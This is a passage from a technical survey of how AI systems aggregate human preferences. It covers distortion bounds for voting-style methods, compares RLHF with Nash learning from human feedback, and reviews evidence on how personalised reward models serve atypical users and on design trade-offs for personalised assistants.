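Ebadian and colleagues also give a method whose distortion grows at the same rate. Each round uses m + 1 items and a new group of people. Each person in the first half of the group finds her favourite, which takes m questions, and gives it a point. Each person in the second half then takes a point away from the item she likes least among those that still have points. The second half has one person fewer, so one point remains, and the item with that point is compared with m new items in the next round. The distortion is at most 6⌈(N − 1)/m⌉ + 1, and each person takes part in only one session. For 100 items and five questions the guarantee is 121, well above the lower bound of 19. If m is N −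 1, one round is enough and the guarantee improves to 5. The best possible guarantee from everyone's complete ranking is 3.

The distortion is much higher if the system cannot adapt its questions:

| What a question may depend on | Distortion grows like | Lower bound for N = 100, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's earlier answers | N/m | 19 |
| Only other people's answers | N/m, plus at most log N | 19 |
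| Only the same person's answers | N²/m², times at most (log m)² | 100 |
| Nothing (fixed in advance) | N²/m | about 2,000 |

These bounds are too pessimistic for a developer who assigns questions at random to a large population. In the proof, the people who compared A are indifferent while everyone else has strong preferences. Random assignment makes this pattern unlikely once many people have compared each pair. The developer can then estimate which item in each pair the majority prefers, even with only one answer per person. Using these majority preferences, the developer can choose an item that, for every other item, either beats it or beats a third item that beats it. A lemma that Ebadian and colleagues use implies that the chosen item's distortion is about 5. For 100 items, this method would take around ten million people.

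Randomness does not help with items nobody has compared. Ebadian and colleagues note that bounded distortion is hopeless when any natural-language statement can be an option, without further assumptions such as that a few features describe the options. A chatbot's possible responses raise the same problem.

### Standard training and Nash learning

Representing preferences as distances assumes a lot of agreement between people. If one person is close to items A and B, anyone else close to A must be fairly close to B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop this assumption. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with inverse temperature β. They study the limit of infinitely many users.

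One answer per person does not identify average utility, and Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. No method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Suppose β = 3 and 14.1 per cent of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives A a utility of 0 and the other responses 0.1. The minority's strong preference for A exactly balances the majority's weak preference against it, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. The average utility is 0.141 for A and 0.086 for any other response. A method cannot tell which response is A, so with 100 responses it will almost always miss it and obtain about 1/1.6 of the achievable utility. As the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority shrinks to match, the ratio approaches the formula's value of 1.66.

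Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, fits one reward model to everyone's answers and trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Its guarantee in this setting is worse than the one the formula gives. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in Gölz and colleagues' model, so the same results apply to it. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in an average vote, and its worst case matches the formula exactly.

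| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning, the lowest possible | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning uses L = 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ, its average slope between 0 and β. Let U(x) be the average utility of response x. In any population, x's share of the vote against y exceeds one half by at most β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)). The same holds for mixes of responses. The Nash mix wins at least half the vote against the mix with the highest average utility, so L times the Nash mix's average utility must be at least ℓ times that highest value. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

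#### When training must stay close to the original model

The last column of the table assumes that training can change the language model without limit. In practice, developers limit how far training changes the model's original mix of responses. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this limit, measured against the best mix the limit allows, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

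Here is an example in the style of Gölz and colleagues, with β = 10. For all but one in 5,000 people, responses A, B and C have utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1. For the rest, B has a utility of 1 and the others 0. C appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B, so the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because a few people strongly prefer it to C, so it gets a higher reward. If the original model almost never writes C, and training is not allowed to change that, RLHF chooses B over A, even though B's average utility is about 500 times lower.

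The example depends on very decisive people and very lopsided data. Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6 as a plausible value, at which the same construction reduces average utility by a factor of about 6. They also prove that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded for any β.

#### More answers from each person

In the example with β = 3, a second answer from each person can distinguish A from the other responses. If people compare A with two different responses and answer independently, 28 per cent choose A both times. If they instead compare any other response with two responses besides A, 25 per cent choose it both times. A method can detect this difference only if it links each person's answers, which neither RLHF nor Nash learning does.

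Gölz and colleagues prove that extra answers do not improve the worst case for a large class of methods. The class includes every method that gives a response at most a 1/N chance of being chosen if it loses the majority vote against each of the others. In the example, a slightly smaller minority would make A such a response, even though its average utility would still be the highest. RLHF without a limit on training and Nash learning are both in this class. Lower distortion therefore requires both more answers per person and a method that sometimes gives such a response more than a 1/N chance. The methods of Aiyer and Shao, which estimate average utility from repeated answers, can do this.

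### Different responses for different groups

An assistant with user accounts can give different users different mixes of responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap and that the system can recognise, for example from a user's settings or instructions. Their method keeps a mix of responses for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for her groups. After she makes one comparison, it updates all of those mixes.

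With enough people, the distortion within every group is at most the value that Gölz and colleagues prove for the whole population. If members of a group share a favourite response and the system is free to give it, the distortion approaches 1. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, reaching the same precision as for the whole population takes about 100 times as many participants in total.

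Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They chose six overlapping groups, including one defined by age and one by coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the group method, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Ordinary Nash learning produced a higher average rating than random service for the whole population, but a lower one for several groups. They chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, so these groups may show larger benefits than those a developer would have available. A group average can also hide atypical members, whom the method treats like everyone else in their groups.

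### Evidence of harm to atypical users

Personalised reward models can also favour common tastes. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) adapted two datasets to make some preferences rare, then compared accuracy for majority and minority users. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users whose preferences had the least support from others. In DSP, three of the five user types made up 5 per cent each.

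| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

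VPL and GPO served minority users on PersonalLLM worse than a model with no personalisation did. GPO's accuracy of 34 per cent is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that it often predicted the majority's choice for people who wanted the opposite. P-RLHF, which learns a set of numbers for each user, did much better.

When Zhao and colleagues gave a model further training on minority data alone, its accuracy for PersonalLLM's minority rose to 86.7 per cent, so that group's preferences were not inherently hard to predict. But the model's accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5 per cent. PAFO is meant to preserve accuracy for both groups. It trains a specialised model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's reward gaps on that group's data. Group membership must be known during training but not afterwards.

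Some of the gap between majority and minority comes from how Zhao and colleagues defined the minority, because a shared model is bound to do worse for people who disagree with most others. Chance alone could explain the results for the worst-served PRISM users, but it cannot explain this gap, because the researchers did not choose the minority by its test scores. The results do not show how large the gap is among real chatbot users.

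Personalisation can also make responses worse in ways that a preference score misses. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) fine-tuned reward models for individual users. On two datasets, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the models became better at predicting preferences but substantially worse on tests of safety and reasoning. On a third, TL;DR, where there was little room for personalisation, none of these abilities changed much. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving language models a user's profile or history led them to amplify social stereotypes and leave out useful options. A user may not notice that options are missing.

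### What a personalised assistant can do

When an assistant is unsure what a user wants, asking is the best option if a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, or if the answer will guide many later responses. But most of the effort of answering falls on people who gain nothing from it. In the example of concise and detailed answers, 90 per cent of users already get the right style without being asked. The assistant also has to know which question to ask, and a user with an unusual preference may never be asked about it.

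If the assistant offers several responses, the user can pick one and the assistant doesn't have to guess which she prefers. But showing both a concise and a detailed answer gives her a second response to read or skip. Before she has answered any questions, this is worthwhile only if the extra effort is less than a tenth as bad for her as getting the wrong style. After she has chosen the detailed answer twice, it is worthwhile if the effort is up to half as bad. Her pick also gives the system another comparison. However, four independent two-way choices of style make 16 versions, and an assistant that books a flight can book only one. The selection must also include something she wants.

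Following the population's preferences requires no effort from users, and it is hard to do better on average when answers are scarce. In tests by Cai and colleagues, one shared reward model predicted real annotators' choices about as well as most personalised models. However, this approach serves the same people badly every time. Using known groups can reduce that harm, but only for people whose group membership helps predict their tastes. The developer also has to decide what following the population means, since the response with the most votes may not have the highest average utility.

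The assistant can also keep the population's default and depart from it only where a user's own answers are informative. If a user chooses the more detailed response in three comparisons about programming, the assistant might give longer explanations of code without changing how it answers questions about health. This limits the damage from a wrong guess and preserves whatever the default does well. However, atypical users get the default for longest. In the example, people who prefer detail began to benefit only with the third answer. For most purposes this approach still seems the best starting point, especially if users can easily correct the assistant or state a preference directly.

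This approach depends on knowing how informative the answers are, and current systems are not good at judging that. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gave a general language model a description of each user and asked it to choose between pairs of texts. It picked the right one 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The right text was the one that shared more words with a reference text, so this tested whether the model could match a user's style rather than predict what she would like. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and they were not necessarily the users for whom the responses were meant.

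Average accuracy alone does not show whether departing from the default helps each user. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared generic and personalised decisions about access permissions for each user separately, and found that some users benefited significantly from personalisation. A developer could run the same comparison and return to the default for users whose results get worse, but the test is unreliable with only a handful of answers per person.

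A particular risk is that the system overestimates how reliable the comparisons are. Suppose it assumes that each choice matches the user's true preference with probability 0.75, but the real figure is 0.6. After the user chooses the detailed response three times, the system calculates a 75 per cent chance that the user prefers detail and switches, when the correct probability is 27 per cent. A developer can check the assumption by asking some users the same question twice. If errors in the two answers are independent, the answers should agree 62.5 per cent of the time at a reliability of 0.75, and 52 per cent of the time at 0.6.
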